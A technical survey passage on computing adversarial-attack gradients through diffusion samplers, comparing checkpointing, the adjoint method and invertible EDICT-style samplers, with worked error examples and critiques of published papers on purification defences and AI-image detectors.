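Let $F$ be the time for a forward pass through the sampler and $B$ the time for a backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation takes $F + B$. Checkpointing takes $2F + B$, because every step runs forward twice. If $B = 2F$, a rule of thumb from training, checkpointing raises the total from $3F$ to $4F$, a third more. An attack that skips the weight gradients may reduce $B$ to about $F$, and the total then rises from $2F$ to $3F$, half more. In the earlier example of a 100-iteration attack on a 100-step purifier with 20 EOT samples, checkpointing doubles the forward evaluations from 200,000 to 400,000 and leaves the backward passes at 200,000.

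Two papers report larger overheads. Du and colleagues found that checkpointing doubled the running time on one CIFAR-10 image. They used a different kind of purifier, an energy-based model, which cleans images by taking many small noisy steps towards ones it rates as more likely. Ordinary backpropagation through this purifier ran out of memory after 150 steps. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) altered noisy recordings so that a diffusion model for cleaning up speech would output a different sentence. They checkpointed the network calls in the model's 25 denoising steps and said this took "roughly 2×" the computation, but gave no measurement.

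Recomputation alone can't double the time, because the ratio $(2F + B)/(F + B)$ reaches 2 only if the backward pass takes no time. Makarov and colleagues may have been counting forward evaluations, which recomputation does double. In Du and colleagues' test, the extra time may come from moving states between the GPU and main memory, or from restarting backpropagation at every step.

Kang and colleagues' timings are off in the other direction, with the two methods differing by at most about 2%. They say this is because a backward pass takes much longer than a forward pass. But that would explain the result only if the forward pass took just a few hundredths of the time of the backward pass, which is far from the usual ratio. The timings may cover different parts of the computation in the two methods.

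Timings from Kassis and colleagues allow another rough check. With 8 copies of an ImageNet image, purification alone took about 25 seconds and a full attack iteration took about 75. That is a ratio of 3, which checkpointing should give when $B = F$. Their other timings give ratios between 2.0 and 3.2, so the check is inconclusive. Still, a third to a half more time than ordinary backpropagation is probably a reasonable estimate if the implementation adds little overhead.

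### When the rebuilt step differs from the original

Checkpointing is exact only if the second run of each step repeats the first. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attack code and found several ways in which this fails. Their own gradient module, DiffGrad, corrects them. They measured the damage as a relative error,

$$e = \frac{\lVert \tilde g - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the correct gradient and $\tilde g$ the faulty one.

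One fault is a rounding mismatch in the time value that indicates how noisy the network's input is. Many purifiers use torchsde, a library for solving stochastic differential equations, which converts the starting time into a PyTorch tensor and subtracts a small amount at each step. If the attacker's code does the same subtraction with ordinary Python numbers, the results round differently, and the network receives slightly different times in the two passes.

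Kassis and colleagues tested this on one fixed CIFAR-10 image, with the same random noise in both versions, for chains of 5 to 100 steps. The relative error passed 90% by 30 steps and reached about 100% at 100 steps, DiffPure's usual setting on this dataset. They conclude that the faulty gradient is "nearly orthogonal" to the correct one, but the relative error alone can't show that. If $r$ is the length of the faulty gradient divided by that of the correct one, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

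$$e^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

An error of 100% is compatible with very different gradients:

- A faulty gradient that points in exactly the right direction but is twice as long has an error of 100%. It would do no harm to PGD, which keeps only the signs.
- One of the correct length at an angle of 60 degrees also has an error of 100%. If its entries behaved like normal random numbers, about two thirds of the signs would still be right.
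- One at a right angle has an error close to 100% only if it is much shorter than the correct gradient. At equal length the error would be 141%.

The angle, or the share of matching signs, would have been more informative to an attacker. An error of this size is still a serious warning, and it is odd that rounding would cause it. Every rebuilt step starts from a correct stored state, so errors in the states can't build up, and changing the last digits of the time should barely affect a smooth network's output. One possible explanation is that some code converts the time to a whole-number step index by dropping the decimals, so 56.99999 selects step 56 instead of 57. Kassis and colleagues attribute the error to rounding that accumulates over the chain, and they propose using the same kind of number in both passes.

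Unreplayed noise often does less damage than one might expect. A random denoising step has the form

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon(z_t,t) + \sigma_t\,\xi_t$$

with its own values of $a_t$ and $b_t$, where $\xi_t$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ its size. The noise term does not contain $z_t$, so it drops out of the Jacobian. A program that rebuilds one step at a time from stored states gets the right gradient even with the wrong noise. With segments of several steps this is no longer true, because the wrong noise in one step changes the input to the next. Kassis and colleagues point to another exception, purifiers whose steps use random numbers in more complicated ways than simple addition.

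PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* reruns a chosen segment during the backward pass. By default, it saves and restores the state of the random number generator so that the rerun draws the same noise. Setting `preserve_rng_state=False` turns this off to save some time. PyTorch does not guarantee matching results if the code inside the segment moves data to a new device. An attacker who writes the loop by hand has to replay the noise explicitly, as Du and colleagues do by storing it with the states.

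A GPU may give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation on identical inputs. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has several routines for the same convolution and may use a different one the second time, which changes the order of the additions and hence the rounding. For DiffPure with 100 steps, Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ from these differences. Forcing cuDNN to select its routines deterministically reduced the error to exactly zero. An error this small can flip the sign only of gradient entries close to zero, so it matters far less than the timing fault.

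### Gradient paths that the loop leaves out

Some purifiers use the original input again at every denoising step. The guided diffusion model for purification (GDMP) nudges each intermediate state towards the incoming image, so that the cleaned picture keeps its content. The input $x$ then affects the loss through the starting state and also directly through every step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;g_{t^*} + \sum_{t=1}^{t^*} g_{t-1}\,\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial x}$$

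The simple loop in the pseudocode returns only the first term. DiffGrad also computes the direct contribution at each rebuilt step and adds it to a running total.

The nudge in the same defence causes a second problem because it is the gradient of a distance between the current state and the input. By default, automatic differentiation treats a gradient it has computed as a constant, so backpropagation leaves out the nudge's dependence on the state and the input. To include it, the attacker has to request second derivatives explicitly.

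Kassis and colleagues compared GDMP gradients with and without these corrections, again on one fixed CIFAR-10 image. At 36 steps, the relative error exceeded 10⁴. By the triangle inequality, the faulty gradient was therefore about 10,000 times as long as the correct one. In the correct gradient, the terms that the simple method omits must cancel nearly all of the terms it keeps. The excess length would not affect PGD, but there is no reason to expect the faulty gradient to point in the same direction as the correct one.

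The defence MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The first term of the formula is therefore zero, and an attack that omits the guidance paths loses the whole gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported robustness collapsed when Kassis and colleagues included these paths and tested each attacked image with many purification runs.

They also found that the code of another attack, DiffHammer, uses different step sizes in the two passes. Each error measurement comes from a single image, except the cuDNN figure, for which they don't give the number of images. The faults are easy to confirm from the code or the mathematics, but the percentages could be quite different for other images, networks or noise draws.

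### Checking a checkpointed gradient

The most direct way to check a checkpointed gradient is to compare it with the gradient from ordinary backpropagation on a chain short enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues found that the two agreed to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. Numbers in 32-bit precision carry about seven significant digits, so two correct calculations can't be expected to agree more closely. The comparison should use a fixed random seed and deterministic GPU routines, and should record the angle between the gradients and the share of matching signs as well as the relative error.

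Testing on a very short chain can miss faults that grow with length, as the timing error did. But for small images, the full chain may fit in memory if the user tests one image at a time. Kang and colleagues' measurements imply roughly 0.12 GB per step for each CIFAR-10 image, so ordinary backpropagation through all 100 steps would need about 12 GB.

Kassis and colleagues checked DiffGrad differently, by comparing every state rebuilt during the backward pass with the one stored in the forward pass. Each pair matched exactly. This check works for samplers of any length and detects wrong times, wrong noise and differences between GPU routines. It can't detect a missing gradient path, because a step can produce the right state while the software treats part of the calculation as a constant. Kassis and colleagues rely on their derivation for the guidance terms, and matching states don't confirm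 that the code implements it correctly.

Ordinary backpropagation can share this blind spot. If the defence's own code cuts the gradient at the guidance term, both methods will leave out the same path and agree perfectly. To catch this, the user can estimate the slope without any backpropagation. Choose a random direction $v$ and a small number $h$, hold all the noise fixed, and compare

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} \quad\text{with}\quad g \cdot v$$

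where $g$ is the checkpointed gradient with respect to the input $x$. Each direction requires only two forward runs of the sampler, with no graph, so the test works on the full chain. It's best to use 64-bit numbers, since the two losses are nearly equal and rounding can otherwise swamp their difference.

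## How does the adjoint method avoid storing the sampler's steps, and why can its gradient be wrong?

While checkpointing stores the state between every two denoising steps, the adjoint method stores only the finished image. It treats the sampler as the solution of a differential equation, recovers the earlier states by solving that equation backwards, and computes the gradient along the way. The result approximates the gradient of the continuous equation and can differ from the gradient of the steps the sampler ran.

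Researchers in optimal control and climate simulation used adjoint equations long before deep learning. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), Ricky Chen, Rubanova and colleagues applied a version that doesn't store intermediate states to neural networks. Li, Wong and colleagues extended it to differential equations with random noise in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020).

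### The adjoint equation

DDIM is already close to a differential equation. Divide each state by the weight of the clean image in it, and measure noise relative to that weight:

$$x_t = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \rho_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The DDIM step then becomes

$$x_{t-1} = x_t + (\rho_{t-1} - \rho_t)\,\epsilon(z_t,t)$$

This is Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation: compute the slope at the current point and follow it in a straight line for the whole step. As the steps shrink, the path approaches a smooth curve. The general form of such an equation is

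$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t)$$

From here on, time $t$ runs from 0 at the noisy state to $T$ at the finished state, and $f$ contains the denoising network.

Let $a(t)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $x(t)$, written as a column. Over a very short time $h$, the state moves from $x(t)$ to about $x(t) + h f(x(t),t)$, so the chain rule gives

$$a(t) \approx \left(I + h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a(t+h)$$

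Subtracting $a(t+h)$ from both sides, dividing by $-h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives the adjoint equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a$$

The attacker knows $a(T)$ from backpropagating through the classifier and, in a latent model, the decoder. Solving the adjoint equation from $T$ back to 0 gives $a(0)$, the gradient at the sampler's starting state. But the matrix $\partial f/\partial x$ depends on $x(t)$, so the solver also needs the state at every moment. The 2018 method recovers it by solving the sampler's own equation backwards from the finished image, side by side with $a$. One backward Euler-type step updates both:

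$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x - h f(\hat x,t), \qquad a \leftarrow a + h\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(\hat x,t)\right)^{\!\top} a$$

Both updates use the value of $\hat x$ from before the step. One forward pass through the network computes $f$, and one backward pass computes the product with $a$. The GPU holds only the current $\hat x$ and $a$ and the activations of one network evaluation, however many steps the sampler takes.

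### DiffPure and the replayed noise

Nie and colleagues used the stochastic version to attack their own defence, DiffPure. Its denoising follows a stochastic differential equation,

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

where $dw$ is a tiny random increment and $g(t)$ sets its size. In DiffPure's notation, the drift is $-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,[x + 2s_\theta(x,t)]$, where $\beta(t)$ is the rate of noising and the score $s_\theta$ is a rescaled noise prediction.

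As with checkpointing, the random term drops out of the Jacobian, so the adjoint equation keeps its form. But the noise does affect the path. To return from the cleaned image to the noisy state, the solver has to subtract the same random increments that the sampler added, in reverse order. With fresh noise it would arrive at a different state and take the derivative there. The combined system, which Nie and colleagues call the augmented equation, is

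$$d\begin{pmatrix} x \\ a \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} f(x,t) \\ -\left(\partial f/\partial x\right)^{\top} a \end{pmatrix} dt + \begin{pmatrix} g(t) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} dw$$

The solver runs the adjoint equation from the finished image back to the start, using the same random noise as the forward pass. It can regenerate that noise from a seed, so memory still doesn't grow with the number of steps.

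The version Nie and colleagues print omits the minus sign in front of the gradient's drift. This looks like a slip, since their proof defines the forward drift as the negative of the reverse drift and then drops the sign. It probably didn't affect their experiments, which used the ready-made adjoint solver in the torchsde library.

### One Euler step, worked through

Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019), in *ANODE*, pointed out that this procedure can return the wrong gradient even when every line of code is correct. A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Take the equation $dx/dt = -x^3$, start at $x = 1$, and make one Euler step of $h = 0.1$. The step computes

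$$x_1 = x_0 - h x_0^3 = 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dx_0} = 1 - 3h x_0^2 = 0.70$$

Ordinary backpropagation and checkpointing both return 0.70. The adjoint method knows only the output, 0.9, so it evaluates the slope and the Jacobian there:

$$\hat x_0 = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.973, \qquad a_0 = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.757$$

It misses the starting point by 0.027, and its gradient is 8% too large. The differential equation's exact solution has a derivative of 0.761 over this interval. The adjoint method therefore estimates the derivative of the continuous equation well, but it is less accurate for the derivative of the step, which an attacker needs because the step produced the image.

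In this example the sign is still right, so PGD would be unaffected. A larger step can make the sign wrong. With $h = 0.5$, the Euler step has a derivative of −0.5, while the adjoint method gives +0.625. With many pixels, the Jacobian is a matrix, and evaluating it at the wrong state can change the gradient's direction as well as its magnitude.

### How the errors build up

Now let the same equation run for ten steps of 0.1:

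| Calculation | Derivative at the start |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the ten steps | 0.154 |
| Correct states, but each Jacobian taken at the step's output | 0.200 |
| Adjoint method, ten backward steps | 0.230 |
| Adjoint method, infinitely small backward steps | 0.227 |
| Exact derivative of the continuous equation | 0.192 |

The adjoint gradient is now 49% too large. More than half of the excess comes from evaluating each Jacobian at the wrong end of its step. The rest comes from the reconstructed path, which drifts from the real one and ends at 0.873 instead of 1.

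Solving the backward equation in finer steps hardly helps, because the solution starts from the coarse sampler's image and follows a smooth path that the sampler never took. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, write that the adjoint method is exact in theory but depends on the numerical solver in practice, and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) repeats this. That description understates the error for a sampler with few steps, because even a perfect solver on the perfect path would return 0.192 instead of the correct 0.154.

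What does help is making the steps smaller in both directions. The mismatch in a single step is proportional to $h^2$, and the number of steps to $1/h$, so the total error is roughly proportional to $h$. In the example, 100 steps of 0.01 bring the excess down to about 4%, and 1,000 steps bring it to about 0.4%. (Gholami and colleagues also give an error proportional to the step size, but then say that it becomes large for small steps, which seems to be a slip.)

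An attacker who uses the sampler only to generate images can choose smaller steps, although this takes more computing time. When the defender uses the sampler to purify inputs, the attacker has to accept the defender's steps.

### When the equation cannot run backwards

Small steps may also fail if the sampler brings different states close together. Running it backwards then pulls nearby states apart and magnifies any error in the finished image. Gholami and colleagues illustrate this with $dz/dt = -100z$, whose solution shrinks by a factor of $e^{100}$ over one unit of time. They report that solving it forwards and then backwards to within 1% takes about 200,000 time steps. With −10,000 in place of −100, solving backwards in double precision can't recover the starting value at all.

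They also treated a single convolution layer with random weights as a differential equation, passed a handwritten digit through it, and tried to recover the digit by solving backwards. The result looked nothing like the original, even with an adaptive solver, which adjusts its own step size. When they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, the adjoint gradient gave lower accuracy than the exact gradient of the discrete steps, and training diverged in the first epoch with one adaptive solver.

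These networks were not diffusion models, but a denoiser has a similar tendency because it is meant to remove differences that look like noise. It should therefore contract the state in those directions, and solving backwards should magnify errors in them. How badly this affects a trained sampler has to be measured. DDIM inversion, which is the same kind of backward solve, usually recovers a similar picture, but that doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient.

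As a remedy, Gholami and colleagues propose differentiating the discrete steps instead of the continuous equation, using a form of checkpointing to fit the calculation into memory. Another option is a solver with an exact algebraic inverse, such as the reversible solvers in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs* (2024), which recompute the forward states without storing them.

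### What constant memory buys

The adjoint method uses much less memory than ordinary backpropagation, but only slightly less than checkpointing, which also has to store the list of states, about 3.3 MB for 50 Stable Diffusion latents.

The adjoint method takes $2F + B$ computation, the same as checkpointing with the same number of steps. The forward solve runs the network once per step. The backward solve runs it again at every step, because it needs $f$ to recover the state, and adds a backward pass. *Diffusion to Confusion* says in its appendix that the adjoint method cannot speed up backpropagation, although in its own timings the method is much faster than checkpointing.

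A more elaborate solver can reduce computation if it takes few enough steps to offset any extra network evaluations within each step. But the attacker then has to generate the image with that solver too, because otherwise the gradient is for a different sampler.

### Did anyone check the gradient?

Nie and colleagues tested their gradient on data drawn from a one-dimensional normal distribution, where a formula gives the exact derivative of the continuous equation. The adjoint gradient approached it steadily as the step size fell. But the ideal score for normal data is a straight-line function of $x$, so the Jacobian is the same at every $x$. Evaluating it at the wrong state gives the same value, so the test can't detect the error in the worked example above. The test also compares the adjoint gradient with that of the continuous equation, not with backpropagation through the discrete steps.

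For the real defence, they used Euler steps of 0.001, which makes 100 steps at their main CIFAR-10 setting. Reducing the step to 0.0001 barely changed robust accuracy. This is some evidence that discretisation error wasn't the main weakness of their attack, because if it were, cutting the error tenfold should have made the attack noticeably stronger. The gradient could still have been wrong at both step sizes for another reason.

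Later papers describe this gradient differently. Yang and colleagues call it a full gradient, while *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purification defence, calls it approximate and the attack flawed. Lee and Kim found that direct backpropagation gave a stronger attack than the adjoint method on SODEF, a defence built on a neural differential equation rather than a diffusion model.

The patch attack in *Diffusion to Confusion* writes DDIM as a differential equation and solves the adjoint equation with Euler's method. According to the paper's appendix, generating the patch takes 2.9 GB of memory and computing the detector loss on 16 scenes takes 5.0 GB, while ordinary backpropagation would need an estimated 26.7 GB for five steps. Five steps from a half-noised latent are large, so discretisation error could matter here.

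The appendix reports that AMB patches reduced a detector's average precision to 8.56%, against 11.62% for another version of the attack (lower is stronger). It does not compare the adjoint gradient with a direct one, and these results can't show how the two gradients compare because the two versions may differ in more than the gradient. An earlier preprint describes three denoising steps, while the appendix describes five for AMB.

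*AdjointDPM* (Pan, Liew and colleagues, 2023) reduces one source of error by solving the equation in the rescaled variables $x$ and $\rho$ from the start of this section. This handles the linear part of each step exactly, so the solver approximates only the network's part. On CIFAR-10 with ten network evaluations, this improved the FID score of the generated images from 9.50 to 4.36. That score measures the forward sampler's output and is only weak evidence about the gradient's accuracy. With Euler's method, the rescaled sampler is DDIM, and the backward solve still evaluates the network at the output of each step instead of its input.

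Pan, Liew and colleagues then attacked a ResNet-50 image classifier by adjusting the starting noise of an ImageNet diffusion model, changing each entry by at most 0.8. Of 830 generated images that the classifier had labelled correctly, it mislabelled 51.2% after the attack. The researchers compare their method with others on image quality and memory, but not on the accuracy of the gradient. Without an attack that uses the full gradient on the same images, it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining 48.8% would have been mislabelled if the attack had used a better gradient.

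The most recent example is an attack on detectors of AI-generated images. One detector, DIRE, uses DDIM inversion to turn an image into noise, reconstructs the image from that noise, and passes the difference between the original and the reconstruction to a classifier. Generated images tend to be reconstructed more accurately than real ones. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, used the adjoint method to compute the gradient of the detector's loss through this process. With 100 attack iterations and a limit of 8 levels per pixel, DIRE's accuracy fell to nearly 0% on images from all four generators they tested. Accuracy fell as far for two other detectors, but neither runs a multistep sampler, so only the DIRE result is evidence about the adjoint method.

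Jiang and colleagues rest their case on the attack's success, which doesn't require an exact gradient. Still, a continuous gradient is an odd fit for DIRE, which measures the difference between an image and its reconstruction after inversion. If a solver followed the differential equation perfectly, inversion and reconstruction would cancel out and return the original image. For a detector that works directly on pixels, the difference therefore comes from discretisation error. A perfectly solved adjoint equation would give the round trip a derivative of exactly 1 in every direction, and the difference a derivative of 0. The useful part of the gradient must come from the finite steps, which the continuous equation leaves out. Comparing the adjoint gradient with direct backpropagation on a short chain would show whether the adjoint solver captures that part or whether the detector is so fragile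 that a poor gradient is enough.

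## Can an invertible sampler recompute its own states?

The adjoint method gives inaccurate gradients because its backward solve passes through states that the sampler never produced. An invertible sampler has a closed-form formula that recovers each earlier state from the next one. The GPU therefore needs to store only the final state, and the recomputed states differ from the originals only by rounding error.

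DDIM has no such formula. Rearranging its step gives

$$z_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - b_t\,\epsilon(z_t,t)}{a_t}$$

and the right-hand side contains the noise prediction at $z_t$, the state it is supposed to recover. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead, which is close but not equal. Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, got rid of the approximation by changing the sampler.

### Two copies of the latent

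EDICT carries two copies of the latent, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and updates each copy with a noise prediction computed from the other. Pan and colleagues use the same denoising step in their attack, IDATA:

$$u_t^x = a_t z_t^x + b_t\,\epsilon(z_t^y,t)$$

$$u_t^y = a_t z_t^y + b_t\,\epsilon(u_t^x,t)$$

Each line is a DDIM step with the usual $a_t$ and $b_t$, except that the network takes the other copy as input. Inverting the pair starts with the second line. Both $u$ values are known, so one network call at $u_t^x$ gives $z_t^y$. A second call, at $z_t^y$, gives $z_t^x$ from the first line. The network doesn't have to be invertible. Wallace and colleagues took the idea from normalizing flows, image generators built from layers that can be inverted with a formula.

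On their own, these updates let the copies drift apart. With 50 steps, the two finished images came out distorted and inconsistent with each other. EDICT therefore mixes the copies after every update:

$$z_{t-1}^x = p\,u_t^x + (1-p)\,u_t^y$$

$$z_{t-1}^y = p\,u_t^y + (1-p)\,z_{t-1}^x$$

The mixing weight $p$ is slightly below 1. Wallace and colleagues normally use 0.93 and found that values from 0.9 to 0.97 generally work for 50 steps. The mixing is also easy to undo:

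$$u_t^y = \frac{z_{t-1}^y - (1-p)\,z_{t-1}^x}{p}, \qquad u_t^x = \frac{z_{t-1}^x - (1-p)\,u_t^y}{p}$$

EDICT's sampler differs from plain DDIM, though Wallace and colleagues report nearly identical images from the two when both start from the same noise. However, *Rex* (2025), a paper on reversible solvers, cites a proof that EDICT's error per step is proportional to the step size, so the total error need not vanish as the steps get smaller. An attacker who only needs a convincing image can tolerate this error, but EDICT can't supply the gradient of a purification defence that runs another sampler.

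### Rebuilding the states during backpropagation

The backward pass starts with the finished pair and the loss gradient for each copy, $g^x$ and $g^y$. It then goes through the steps in reverse order, recovering the states and passing the gradient back together. In the code, `vjp(e, u, h)` is the vector `h` multiplied by the derivative of the prediction `e` with respect to its input `u`:

```
for t = 1, 2, ..., N:
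    # undo the mixing and send the gradient through it
    uy = (zy - (1-p)*zx) / p
    ux = (zx - (1-p)*uy) / p
    k  = gx + (1-p)*gy
    hx = p*k
    hy = (1-p)*k + p*gy

    # undo the second update
    e  = eps(ux, t)                  # builds a graph for this call
    zy = (uy - b[t]*e) / a[t]
    hx = hx + b[t]*vjp(e, ux, hy)
    gy = a[t]*hy
    free the graph

    # undo the first update
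    e  = eps(zy, t)                  # builds a graph for this call
    zx = (ux - b[t]*e) / a[t]
    gy = gy + b[t]*vjp(e, zy, hx)
    gx = a[t]*hx
    free the graph
```

Apart from rounding error, this returns the full gradient of the coupled sampler. The GPU holds only the current pair, its gradients and the activations of one network call, regardless of the chain's length.

Each call in the loop both recovers a state and builds the graph that carries the gradient. A denoising step therefore needs four forward evaluations, two to make the image and two on the backward pass. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024) count six in *DITTO*, a method for steering music generators, because they assume that the program first inverts the step and then runs it forwards again to build the graph. A general-purpose library may well work that way, but a loop written for EDICT can avoid the extra two.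 Even that loop needs twice as many forward evaluations as checkpointed DDIM, which needs only two per step.

### DOODL and its released code

*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul et al., 2023) was the first paper to optimise a starting latent against a classifier's loss through EDICT. Its method, direct optimization of diffusion latents (DOODL), was designed to make Stable Diffusion generate bird species, dog breeds and aircraft that were rare or absent in its training data, using the gradients of a classifier that could recognise them. An attacker can use the same method with a loss that rewards misclassification.

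DOODL runs 50 EDICT steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with $p = 0.93$. It decodes both copies, takes 16 random crops of each image, and averages the classifier's loss over the two images. It then backpropagates this loss to the starting latent, clips each entry of the gradient to a magnitude of 0.001, adds momentum and a little random noise, and updates the latent. Finally, it averages the two starting copies, which stops them drifting apart between updates, and rescales the result to the norm of the original noise.

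The images moved closer to real photographs of the target classes. FID, an image-quality score, fell by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, while guidance based on a one-step estimate of the finished image raised it for all three. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the gradient through 50 steps carried useful information.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that ordinary backpropagation would need nearly a terabyte of memory for the best diffusion models. They rejected checkpointing because, with memory held constant, it would multiply the computation for a backward pass by the number of steps. The computation grows that much only if the program is not allowed to store even the small states between steps.

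The released DOODL code seems to store the sampler's states. Novack and colleagues report that it uses ordinary checkpointing instead of EDICT's invertibility. Salesforce's *Official Implementation of DOODL*, however, says the code combines EDICT with MemCNN, a library for invertible networks, to keep memory constant "without significant runtime increase". MemCNN's `keep_input` setting turns its memory saving on or off, so the code could use the library and still keep its inputs. Results from this code may therefore not test rebuilt states.

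Novack and colleagues also compared DOODL with their own method, which checkpoints plain DDIM, on the task of making generated music follow a given loudness curve:

| Method | Steps | Seconds per update | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointed DDIM | 20 | 1.86 | 5.00 |
| DOODL | 20 | 4.18 | 8.27 |
| Checkpointed DDIM | 50 | 4.47 | 5.09 |
| DOODL | 50 | 10.04 | 8.31 |

DOODL took about 2.2 times as long per update and needed about as many updates to reach the target. Its extra 3.3 GB of memory can't come from the stored latents, since going from 20 to 50 steps added only 0.04 GB. A more likely cause is that the program holds the activations of two network calls when it rebuilds an EDICT step.

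### The memory saving in IDATA

*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier classifier attack, also borrowed from EDICT. It generates pictures that people can recognise but automated solvers misread. Its published algorithm uses the classifier's gradient to adjust both copies of the latent at every step and then averages them into one. The two copies can't be recovered from their average, so the attack provides little evidence about whether a sampler can recompute its states.

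Pan and colleagues do rely on it. They run the usual latent attack loop on two copies of the photograph. Using the inverse formulas, they move both copies 20 steps toward noise on a 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.0 schedule, and add the perturbation $\delta$ there. The loss rewards errors by the surrogate classifier on both finished images and penalises their LPIPS distance from the original. After 20 updates, the first copy becomes the adversarial image.

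Converting a photograph to noise and back doesn't recover it exactly here, even with $\delta = 0$, because the two directions use different guidance scales. Pan and colleagues set the scale to 0 for the conversion to noise, which ignores the text prompt, and to 1 for denoising, where the prompt is the name of the true class. This mismatch doesn't harm the gradient, because the backward pass only has to retrace the denoising run and can use the same scale of 1.

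A second component restricts $\delta$ to coarse structure. A wavelet transform splits the latent into a half-resolution version, which holds the broad shapes, and the remaining fine detail. The attack changes only the first part. Pan and colleagues tested this restriction and the invertible sampler separately:

| Invertible sampler | Coarse structure only | Average success (%) | LPIPS | Peak memory (GB) |
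|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1 | 0.162 | 37.9 |
| No | Yes | 64.4 | 0.143 | 37.9 |
| Yes | No | 67.3 | 0.159 | 13.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0 | 0.138 | 13.1 |

The invertible sampler cut peak memory by 65%. Average attack success rose slightly, by 0.2 points without the restriction and 0.6 points with it. These differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the coupled sampler weakens the attack. But rebuilding the states adds at least 800 network calls to the 800 that make the images, bringing the total to twice that of checkpointed DDIM. Pan and colleagues report no running time.

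They compare against an attack that stores everything. Checkpointing plain DDIM should also fit within about 13 GB, since it needs the activations of one step and decodes one image instead of two. Compared with checkpointing, the invertible sampler saves only the memory for the 20 stored latents, about 250 kilobytes at this image size.

### Whether a deeper chain helps

Pan and colleagues argue that lower memory lets an attacker work through deeper chains, and that these produce better attacks. The memory ablation doesn't test the second claim, because it keeps the depth constant. They tested that claim separately by varying the number of steps, requiring LPIPS, a measure of visible change, to stay at or below 0.14. Shallower chains transferred less well. The images had an LPIPS of 0.13 at 20 steps and exceeded the limit at 24. The maximum useful depth under this limit is therefore somewhere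 between 20 and 24 steps, and an attacker with unlimited memory would gain little by going deeper.

The depth test also changes chain length and starting noise together, because on a fixed 50-step schedule a longer chain starts from a noisier latent. The added noise by itself gives the attack more room to alter the picture. Denoising from the same starting noise level in 5, 10 or 20 steps would separate the two effects. If the attack succeeded equally often at each length, the benefit would come from the noise, and the attacker could get it with a much shorter chain.

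### How rounding errors grow

EDICT's formulas are exact on paper, but computers round. Subtracting the second mixing equation from the first shows what mixing does to the gap between the copies:

$$z_{t-1}^x - z_{t-1}^y = p^2\left(u_t^x - u_t^y\right)$$

With $p = 0.93$, each denoising step shrinks the gap to 0.865 of its size. Undoing the step has to stretch it again by $1/0.865 = 1.156$, along with any rounding error it contains. Counting the mixing alone, an error in the finished pair grows by these factors:

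| Mixing weight $p$ | Gap kept per step | Error growth, 20 steps | Error growth, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 68 | 38,000 |
| 0.93 | 0.865 | 18 | 1,400 |
| 0.97 | 0.941 | 3.4 | 21 |

Half precision rounds a number by up to about 0.05%. Multiplied by 18, that error grows to roughly 0.9% of the number's size, which may be tolerable, but multiplied by 1,400 it reaches about 70%, and the rebuilt pair would be useless. In 32-bit precision, the same 50 steps leave an error below 0.01%. Each rebuilt step also adds its own rounding error.

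The updates between the mixings change these figures, probably for the better. EDICT needs mixing because the updates push the two copies apart during denoising, so undoing the updates brings the copies back together. In the earlier case, where the data are independent standard normal numbers, the gap error on Stable Diffusion's noise schedule grows by only about 8 over 20 steps and peaks at about 13 on a 50-step chain. But errors in the average of the two copies can still grow, as in any backward solve through a denoiser.

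Wallace and colleagues saw this problem when they generated images in 50 steps with different mixing weights, then ran the formulas backwards to recover the starting latents. When $p$ was too small, the copies diverged on the way back. They therefore run EDICT in 64-bit precision instead of the model's usual half precision, which makes the growth in the table harmless but takes more memory and time.

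Their better-known test goes in the other direction. They turned 5,000 photographs into noise and back, and the error was no larger than that of Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder alone. In this test, the stretching comes first, and denoising then shrinks the errors it produced. Backpropagation does these in the reverse order, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the states used for the gradient are accurate.

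If the recomputed states are wrong, the gradient is wrong too, as with the adjoint method. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the inverses of trained invertible networks can magnify errors until the rebuilt values overflow. It also measures the angle between the gradient computed from rebuilt values and the one computed from stored values. Many invertible networks divide by a learned number that can come close to zero. EDICT avoids this possible source of error because it divides by $p$ and by $a_t$, and $a_t$ is never below 1.

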